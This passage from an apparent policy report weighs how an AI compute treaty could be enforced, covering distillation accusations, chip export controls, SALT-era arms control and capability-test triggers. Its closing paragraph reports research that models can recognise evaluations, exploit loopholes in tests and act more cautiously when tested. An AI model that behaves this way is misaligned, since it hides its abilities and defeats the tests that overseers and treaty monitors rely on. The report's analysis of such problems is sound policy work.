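| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

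These numbers do not measure how much training data each company obtained. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. But the counts also omit transcripts that companies bought. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

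OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was distilling US models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes attempts since early July to extract reasoning that the company's models hide from users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports a peak of 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users in late July, though OpenAI said the requests were "not necessarily successful". OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out.

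US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation attacks on AI models in an advisory on September 8. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a common, neutral technique. Moonshot had already denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment on an earlier accusation. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called that accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

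Much of this argument is about permission. US companies also distill their own models, but they object when competitors do it with fake accounts and against their terms. Permission doesn't matter for a treaty that limits capability, because a model distilled with permission may be just as capable as one distilled without it.

### How much did distillation contribute?

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but nobody has published a measurement that would confirm this. The US disclosures do not quantify how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3, outside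 researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

Settling the question would require training the same student model twice, once with the collected exchanges and once without. Only the accused companies could do this with the actual data. Counting exchanges is no substitute, because a student model may learn more from a few well-chosen examples than from millions of routine ones. Anthropic says its own tests produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. Its logs, which no outsider has checked, are good reason to believe that several companies collected Claude's answers in bulk, but the logs don't support any particular estimate of how far behind those companies would otherwise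 be.

Anthropic also argues that chip controls limit distillation because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. But the estimate above suggests that training on copied answers takes few chips. Anthropic's claim is more convincing for reinforcement learning, where the teacher model writes problems or grades attempts, but the student model makes those attempts on the distiller's own hardware.

Developers of closed models can make distillation harder. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports early evidence from Anthropic that new defenses reduced the data distillers collected from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. But distillers can switch to other models. Z.ai gave up on Anthropic's well-protected Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's best one. In October, anonymous sources said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied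 heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs after Anthropic tightened its defenses, but no public technical evidence supports this.

A distiller using an open-weight teacher needs no account that could be banned, and it can make as many exchanges as its own chips allow. American developers may use Chinese teachers too. Thinking Machines, a US company, reportedly used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to write some early training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

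### What chips still decide

A government can copy a model in hours, but its supply of chips limits how much it can use the copy. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP uses about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per token. At a tenth of their peak rate, 16 H100s could generate about 500 tokens a second, or 43 million a day. A data center with 100,000 H100s could run 6,250 copies and generate 270 billion tokens a day. Models that use only part of their network for each token would run faster on both the 16 chips and the data center, but the data center would still generate 6,250 times as many tokens.

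A cap on chips limits how much total work an existing model can do. It also limits speed to some extent, because operators can often get answers faster by spreading one copy of the model over more chips.

Ord argues that stolen weights lose value as models need more computation for each answer. Suppose training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-5 and developers improve results by using 100 times as much computation per task. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. For anyone who wants to run the model at scale, inference would be most of the total cost, so free weights would save relatively little. Ord makes an exception for people who need excellent answers to only a few questions. The same argument and exception apply to open-weight models, which would be less attractive to users and spread less capability, though Ord expects only a modest reduction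 in their importance.

The weights also don't provide the computing power to train a larger successor. A run with ten times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would take 16 H100s about 2,000 years at 40 percent utilization. Governments that control large clusters can prevent that run even if they can't find any copy of the old model. They have much less control over smaller changes to the old model. At the same utilization, 16 undeclared H100s could take about six months to complete all the further training that MIRI's draft allows.

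## What do the chip export controls on China show?

No treaty limits AI's physical inputs, so the closest real-world test is the US attempt to keep advanced chips from China. Since October 2022, Chinese developers have had trouble getting the best hardware but have been free to improve their methods. This test is rough because the controls apply to only one country, are widely evaded and keep changing.

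### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department first restricted exports of all advanced chips with certain characteristics in October 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed as fast as an H100 but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the department tightened the rule and ended H800 sales to China.

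Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes slowly but has fast memory, so it suits inference. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth before the United States began requiring a license in April 2025. Together, those chips could compute only about as fast as 220,000 H100s. That works out to over $80,000 for the computing speed of one H100, but buyers were paying for the memory, which the rule did not limit.

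In May 2025 President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a broader attempt to restrict access to US chips, and later allowed sales of the stronger H200 with a 25 percent charge (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). The licensing policy also requires evidence that the exports will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers (Epoch AI, *AI chip components documentation*).

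Few H200s seem to have reached China this way. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Chinese customers must use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. A company that obeyed both rules could not use the chips anywhere. This is consistent with Bessent's remark in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s.

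Officials have also tried to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a market review by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that on May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department extended its licensing requirement to any buyer with a Chinese parent company. Wing considers the offshore loophole closed, but in November the department still saw a need for rules against remote access.

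### China's share of the chips

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or 7 to 13 percent counting smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the share excluding smuggled chips has fallen over time and is smaller than that of any single top American cloud company.

China's own chip production adds fairly little. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship.

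Even that output depends on foreign parts. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and about a third of the 1.5 million chips would use stockpiled or smuggled memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. They would equal more than three times Huawei's 2026 output.

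Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. It has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 and uses roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing rate. At 40 percent utilization, it could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, though Huawei's less mature software would probably make it slower. The controls have kept China far behind in scale, but not below the training limits that treaty drafters have in mind.

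### What the lags measure

Several groups have estimated how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the leading models. The two categories overlap, because the best open-weight models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

| Comparison | Period or test date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, general tests (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
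| Open and closed models, general tests (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The Epoch AI figure in the first row is the most relevant to export controls because it compares countries. The better-known four-month figure is on the low side because Epoch AI counted a near tie as catching up. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If the open model had to score higher than the leading model, the lag would be six months.

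The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The comparison also leaves out models that leading companies have not released. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, and *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make them look worse than they are.

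The hacking figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The researchers also set the models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they think would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

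The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse in the simulated network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on that test was therefore longer than the headline range. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such simulations, and it warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

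These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's measure of the general lag grew from three months to four, but the earlier average covers years when Meta's American Llama models were among the best open ones. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July, the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's newest model well below the latest leaders in hacking ability.

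A lag in months also says nothing about whether a country has enough chips to run its best model for everyone who wants it.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known evidence against the controls comes from DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, which put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. When the company followed with R1, a reasoning model built on V3, investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day, according to Wing.

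DeepSeek got its figure of about $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That much computing takes about eight weeks on its 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, and it counts only eight weeks' rent, which is much less than the price of the chips. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs accounted for 10 to 23 percent of spending on research and development compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the whole effort would have used about $24 million to $56 million of computing.

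DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that computes as fast as an H100 and that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The first version of the controls had hardly weakened this hardware, though DeepSeek's engineers had to work around its slower connections. Chatham House is therefore only partly right to credit DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data "rather than access to the most advanced chips". V3 is better evidence of a loophole in the controls and good engineering than of what a developer can do without good chips.

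### Better models from similar training runs

DeepSeek's later models are stronger evidence that better methods got around the limit. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its capability scores.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
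| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek's models gained 13 points in less than a year with only about a quarter more training compute. Part of the gain came from reasoning at length, which DeepSeek V3 did not do. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, a gap smaller than the margin of error. It used perhaps a tenth of GPT-5's training compute.

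The formula for how long a training limit lasts implies that a developer with a tenfold shortage of compute should be about ten months behind if training methods become 16 times as efficient each year, which is Scher's median estimate, and more than two years behind if they become three times as efficient. Kimi K2.5 was less far behind than either figure. Its developer may have improved its methods unusually fast, or it may have had help that the formula doesn't include, such as answers from American models.

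For a treaty, the compute figures matter more than the lags. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and even DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, were trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A training limit set at that level in 2024 would have permitted all three.

### Signs of a shortage

Chinese developers describe chips as a serious constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

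Lin's complaint fits the earlier finding that a chip shortage limits wide use of AI more than it limits a single impressive result. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But revenue is a poor measure of use because prices differ so much. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

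Those low prices are some evidence against a severe shortage, since a company that can't meet demand would normally charge more. However, they may reflect efficient models or a willingness to lose money. Publishing the weights also eases the shortage, because customers abroad can run the model on someone else's chips.

Chinese chips can partly replace Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for domestic chips is unstable and poorly documented. But they can train on domestic chips at a higher cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, but treats the claim as unverified.

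Both readings can be true. Better methods let Chinese developers produce models close to the leaders', but the chip shortage still limits how large those models are, how many experiments the developers can run and how many customers they can serve.

### Other explanations for the small gap

Chinese developers have had more computing power than the controls were supposed to leave them. Some bought chips before each rule took effect. Smugglers also supplied chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had supplied 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

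Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which the ownership figures leave out. As of April 2026, US rules generally permitted this. Nobody has published a good total for these rentals, so Chinese developers could have access to a share of the world's computing power well above the share China owns.

China also gets chipmaking tools by indirect routes. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that Chinese imports through Singapore reached a record $5.7 billion and those through Malaysia $3.4 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell to about $2 billion. Much of this trade may be legal, but counting only direct shipments would make the controls look more effective than they are.

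Distillation could shrink the lag without better algorithms or more chips, but nobody knows how much it contributed. It may help less with some skills than with others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason Kimi K3 is weak at hacking.

Smaller budgets may explain some of the chip shortage in China that people attribute to the export controls. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the Stanford figures in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out state funding, but the difference is so large that Chinese developers might have had fewer chips than American ones even without the controls.

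The changing rules make it hard to separate these effects. The developer of a model released in 2026 may have run experiments on H800s bought in 2023, trained the model on smuggled Blackwells and served customers with H20s. No period of the past four years shows what one stable rule would have done.

### One restricted country or two

The controls slowed the growth of China's computing power relative to that of the United States but never capped it. DeepSeek's largest training run with a published estimate roughly tripled in size between V3 and V4-Pro, and Horinger went from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents in about fourteen months. A treaty with a fixed limit on training runs would have forbidden DeepSeek's increase, and one that stopped chip production would have prevented much of Horinger's. Negotiators therefore can't learn from the last four years how quickly capability would rise if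 training runs stopped growing.

Chinese developers were also catching up with American companies that kept moving ahead. Under a mutual limit, neither side would have a less restricted rival to follow for long. The short lags are therefore good evidence of how quickly a restricted developer can reach an existing capability, but much weaker evidence of how quickly two restricted countries would reach a new one.

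The smuggling figures apply only partly to a treaty. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so Chinese authorities have no reason to help the United States find them. A government that had signed a treaty would have a duty to enforce it and admit inspectors. It might still cheat, and hidden chips would be harder to find if they had changed hands in secret for years. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a way to identify computing companies' customers even to enforce its current policies. Treaty inspectors would need the same information.

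The controls offer some evidence that limits on chip production can work. China has spent years and a great deal of money trying to replace foreign suppliers, but Epoch AI still expects China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, to remain at roughly the 5-nanometer level, several steps behind TSMC, until at least the end of the decade. If a rich country trying to overcome a restriction on lithography machines can't do it in that time, inspectors would probably have enough warning of a secret attempt to build a modern chip industry.

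However, a one-sided control gives its target a strong reason to make that attempt. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. If they are right, American negotiators would have to offer China a limit that also applied to American developers, rather than simply turn the present controls into a treaty.

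## How can a treaty keep up with technology that changes after it is signed?

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with SALT I, their first agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, signed in May 1972. It froze the number of missile launchers (underground silos and the launch tubes on submarines), which are slow to build and can be counted in satellite images. But SALT I did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and American engineers already knew how to fit several on one missile.

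### More warheads in the same silos

SALT I let the United States keep its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It capped submarine tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, above the 656 and 740 they had, but each country had to retire older launchers to add new ones.

The new technology was the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, which lets one missile send warheads to several targets. According to FAS's *SALT 1*, the United States had not added a missile since 1967 but was fitting MIRVs to the ones it had. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, report that the first Minuteman III missiles, with up to three warheads each, went on alert in August 1970. By July 1975 there were 550. If each carried three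 warheads, the number of American land-based warheads had grown from about 1,050 to about 2,150 with no new silos.

The Soviet Union started later. Norris and Cochran's estimates include weapons on submarines and bombers.

| End of year | Soviet strategic warheads | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2,550 | SALT I signed in May |
| 1977 | 4,518 | SALT I's five-year limits on missiles ran out |
| 1979 | 6,700 | SALT II signed in June |
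| 1985 | 9,997 | SALT II was due to expire |
| 1989 | 11,540 | Highest total |

Outsiders could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the counts differ. For the end of 1980, Norris and Cochran give 7,488 and the Pentagon gave 7,000, while a British minister quoted in Hansard (1980) assumed maximum loads and put the total at about 8,500. By all three counts, the number had more than doubled since 1972.

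The negotiators of SALT I took MIRVs into account. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a Pentagon history, explains that the Soviet Union got a higher ceiling on launchers because the United States was ahead in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy. That lead shrank as the Soviet Union modernized its missiles. Pentagon officials came to fear that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could destroy America's land-based force in a surprise attack.

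A government may deliberately leave a gap in a treaty because it expects to benefit from the gap. For example, a country with the best training methods could prefer a cap on chips that doesn't restrict algorithms, but it might regret that choice once its rival had the same methods.

### The five percent rule

The SALT I negotiations took three years, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)*. SALT II took from November 1972 to June 1979. In November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Both limits were still in the treaty that Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed four and a half years later. By the end of 1979, the Soviet Union had 2.4 times as many warheads as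 at the end of 1974.

The text of SALT II, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, contains several rules meant to keep up with new technology. Each side could have a combined total of 1,320 bombers with long-range cruise missiles and missiles with MIRVs (multiple warheads that can hit separate targets). At most 1,200 of these could be missiles with MIRVs, including no more than 820 based on land. A land-based missile could carry at most ten warheads, and a submarine missile at most fourteen. These limits still allowed up to 13,520 warheads on the 1,200 missiles, twice the Soviet total in 1979. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes SALT II's limits on MIRVs as only moderate.

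Satellites can't see inside a missile, so SALT II counted launchers by missile type. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted as having them, whatever it actually held.

Each country could also introduce only one new type of land-based missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from those already tested in its number of stages or kind of fuel, or by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or payload. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type, the SS-25, which the Soviets said was a modernized version of an older missile.

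The rule covered what outsiders could measure but not guidance, and a more accurate missile can be the same size and weight as the one it replaces. Pentagon officials had argued during the talks that no agreement could protect American silos without limiting missile accuracy.

It took 19 years to move from counting launchers to limiting warheads directly. START, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and capped the total. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. Both treaties let inspectors visit missile bases, whereas the SALT agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence.

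### A commission with no power over the numbers

In December 1972 the two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where their representatives met to deal with problems under the agreements. Under SALT II, it was to discuss ambiguous behavior, agree on how to dismantle weapons, and keep a shared count of each side's forces. It was also to consider changes in the strategic situation and proposals for amendments.

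It could not change a limit itself. Both governments had to agree to any amendment to SALT II and then ratify it the same way as the treaty, which in the United States required two-thirds of the Senate. SALT II itself was never ratified, because President Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to put off its vote. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the two countries signed along with SALT I, was in force for about thirty years. They amended it once, in 1974, according to *SALT Treaties*.

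A commission of this kind would still be useful for AI, because somebody has to decide whether a new chip counts as one chip or two, or whether a training run that builds on an old model is a new run. But negotiators shouldn't expect it to keep a FLOP limit up to date if each change has to go back to the Senate.

### How AI differs from missiles

Soviet warheads increased by about 15 percent a year between 1972 and 1979, as MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, weakened the ceilings on launchers. Algorithmic progress is much faster. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a fixed training limit would weaken as much in eleven months as the launcher ceilings did in those seven years. If it falls 16-fold each year, which is Scher's median, that would take about four months.

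MIRVs also had to be built and installed one missile at a time. The United States took five years to deploy 550 Minuteman IIIs. By contrast, a developer with a better training method can use it on every chip it owns as soon as the software is ready.

A missile can lift only so much weight, so one with MIRVs could carry at most around ten or fourteen warheads. Nobody knows of a similar limit on what a developer can get out of 10^24 FLOP. Other countries could also see missile tests, while a company can test a new training method on a few chips in an ordinary building.

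Daley adds that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other, but a country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has no such reason for restraint. He therefore borrows methods from arms control without assuming that the politics will be the same.

Negotiators failed to anticipate changes in technology long before MIRVs. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre give the example of poison gas. Before the First World War, countries banned releasing it from projectiles, but not by other means. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters.

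### Letting a technical body change the limit

The simplest remedy is to put the FLOP figure in an annex and let a technical body change it without a new treaty. MIRI intends its draft treaty to work this way, with thresholds that can change "as needed". The draft also allows for exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so regulators could lower the general limit without stopping all of that work. The draft is only a proposal, so nobody has used these powers.

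Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already requires the European Commission to amend the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The threshold has not changed in the more than two years since the Act came into force.

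That doesn't necessarily mean the process has failed. The Commission uses the threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, so it would be more likely to raise the threshold as training runs grew than to lower it as methods improved. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, so the exact number matters less than it would in a ban.

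Governments have accepted binding treaty changes without ratifying each one. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the schedule for reducing a chemical the treaty already covers, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. The change binds every party, normally after six months. The parties have tightened schedules several times. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

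An AI treaty could make the same distinction. Lowering a training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would be an adjustment. Extending the treaty to inference, or to the computation used to generate training data, would be a new kind of control that governments might insist on ratifying. Negotiators could avoid some of those ratifications by covering such activities from the start, even if the initial limits were too loose to have any immediate effect.

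Even if the body measures progress correctly, a delay in acting makes the new limit too high. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year and the limit takes d years to come into force, it will be g^d times too high when it does.

| Delay | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times too high | 1.6 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 18 months | 5.2 | 15 | 64 |

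The Commission's objection period alone takes three to six months, and an annual review followed by six months of argument could take eighteen months. With a delay as long as the SALT II talks, the limit would be about 1,400 times too high even at g = 3. Negotiators can allow for a short delay by setting each limit lower at the start. At g = 3, an eighteen-month delay requires a limit about five times lower, on top of any margin the parties want for other reasons.

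Pistillo and colleagues also want every compute threshold to come with a way to update it. Their history of such thresholds shows the risk of making changes too easy. President Biden introduced the first one by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Reductions that need no vote

A treaty could instead lower the limit automatically, say by a factor of three every January. The main advantage is political, because the next cut happens even if the parties deadlock, so whoever wants a looser limit has to persuade the others. If the limit is in an annex that the parties must agree to update, a deadlock leaves the old number in force, and it becomes less effective as technology improves.

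The difficulty is choosing the schedule without knowing g.

Tying the limit to an index of measured progress would reduce the guesswork, much as pensions can rise with measured inflation instead of by a fixed percentage. Each year, a technical body could train small models with the best known methods and record how much compute they needed to reach the same score on a harmless test. If that amount had fallen fourfold, the limit would too. The training runs could be far below any dangerous size and would cost little.

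But the result would apply only to small runs, and some methods save much more compute in large ones. The body could use only the methods it knew about, so a company or country that kept its best methods secret would make progress look slower and keep the limit higher. The index would therefore be more reliable for setting a minimum rate of reduction than for setting the full rate.

Negotiators also have to check whether an automatic change would tighten or loosen a limit. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, which the governor vetoed, covering models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but only if the computing cost more than $100 million. At MIRI's price of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost exactly $100 million. If the price halved, a run would have to reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP to cost that much, so the threshold would double without a vote. The cost condition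 made sense for sparing small companies, but in a treaty it would loosen the limit every time chips got cheaper.

### Limiting chips without a FLOP figure

The parties could cap chips instead of FLOP, as SALT I capped missile launchers. They would never have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and companies would not have to reveal their training methods to a technical body.

The countries in a treaty would still have to keep its definition of a chip up to date, because chip designers can quickly work around it. Nvidia made first the H800 and then the H20 to fall just outside US export controls.

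A better approach might be to adapt SALT II's new-type rule. The treaty could list the chips existing on a certain date and treat any chip as new if its computing speed, memory size, memory speed or connection speed differed by more than 5 percent from those of the listed chips. New types would need approval before production. The H800 and H20 would both have needed approval because each differed from earlier chips in at least one of these respects, even though neither exceeded the export limits in force when Nvidia designed it.

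Such a cap on chips would have the same weakness as the missile version. Better software improves what an unchanged chip can do, just as better guidance makes an unchanged missile more accurate, and neither changes anything that inspectors measure. The cap avoids arguments over revising a number only because it doesn't try to account for better algorithms. Negotiators would have to accept that it slows AI progress without holding capability at any particular level, or add one of the other methods.

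### Tying the limit to what models can do

The remaining option is to tie limits to capability itself. Lamberth and Scharre describe a successful treaty, the ban on blinding lasers, that contains no technical numbers. It forbids weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power, so the wording doesn't go out of date as lasers improve. This approach would be hard to copy for general AI models, because developers train them for many purposes at once and may not know in advance that a model will be good at hacking.

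MIRI says it would ideally put thresholds directly on capabilities. To do this, the parties to a treaty could agree on a set of tests, and a model that passed them would trigger a consequence such as a tenfold cut in the training limit or a pause in larger runs.

The case for a trigger is strong in principle. A trigger responds to the ability the parties fear, whether it came from better algorithms, running the model for longer or training on another model's answers, so the parties would not have to estimate g. It also spares harmless work, since the limit stays the same until a model passes the test. A demonstration that a model can break into a company network may persuade a reluctant government more easily than an argument about how many FLOP such a model needs.

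A trigger may still come too late. If a lawful model passes a test for the ability the parties want to prevent, the treaty has already failed. The test therefore has to measure an easier ability that usually appears first, and the parties have to guess how long they will have before the other follows. Abilities can also improve in jumps, as the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did in April 2026, and a large enough jump could give a model both abilities at once.

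### What tests find in practice

Governments tested several models in 2026, but only after developers had trained them. AISI, for example, measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are open-weight models. If the results had been bad, governments could have tightened the rules for later models, but they could not have recalled these two.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, monitors could pause any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to test the unfinished model. This would only partly solve the problem, because much of the recent improvement in AI comes from post-training, and a model that looks harmless at the end of pre-training may become dangerous later.

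Tests can also miss abilities that a finished model has. MIRI mentions that testers often fail to get a model's best performance and that test results may not carry over to the real world. In Ruiloba Portilla's 2026 data, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 14 times as many tokens as those trained with 10^25 to reach the same score on a science test. A tester who stopped at the smaller number of tokens would probably have concluded that the models trained with less compute lacked the ability.

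The choice of test also affects when a treaty's trigger goes off. GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on one of AISI's two kinds of hacking test and almost seven months behind on the other, so a trigger based on one could have gone off months earlier or later than a trigger based on the other. A test can also overstate a model's ability, because developers can tune the model to do well on a public test. A private set of tasks would help, but every party would have to trust whoever kept it secret.

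A newer problem is that models may recognize a test. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed because models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in tests. If a model behaves more cautiously whenever it detects a test, a low score is weak evidence of what it would do for a user. Testers can make the tests more realistic or train the model further to bring out its abilities, though further training requires access to its weights.

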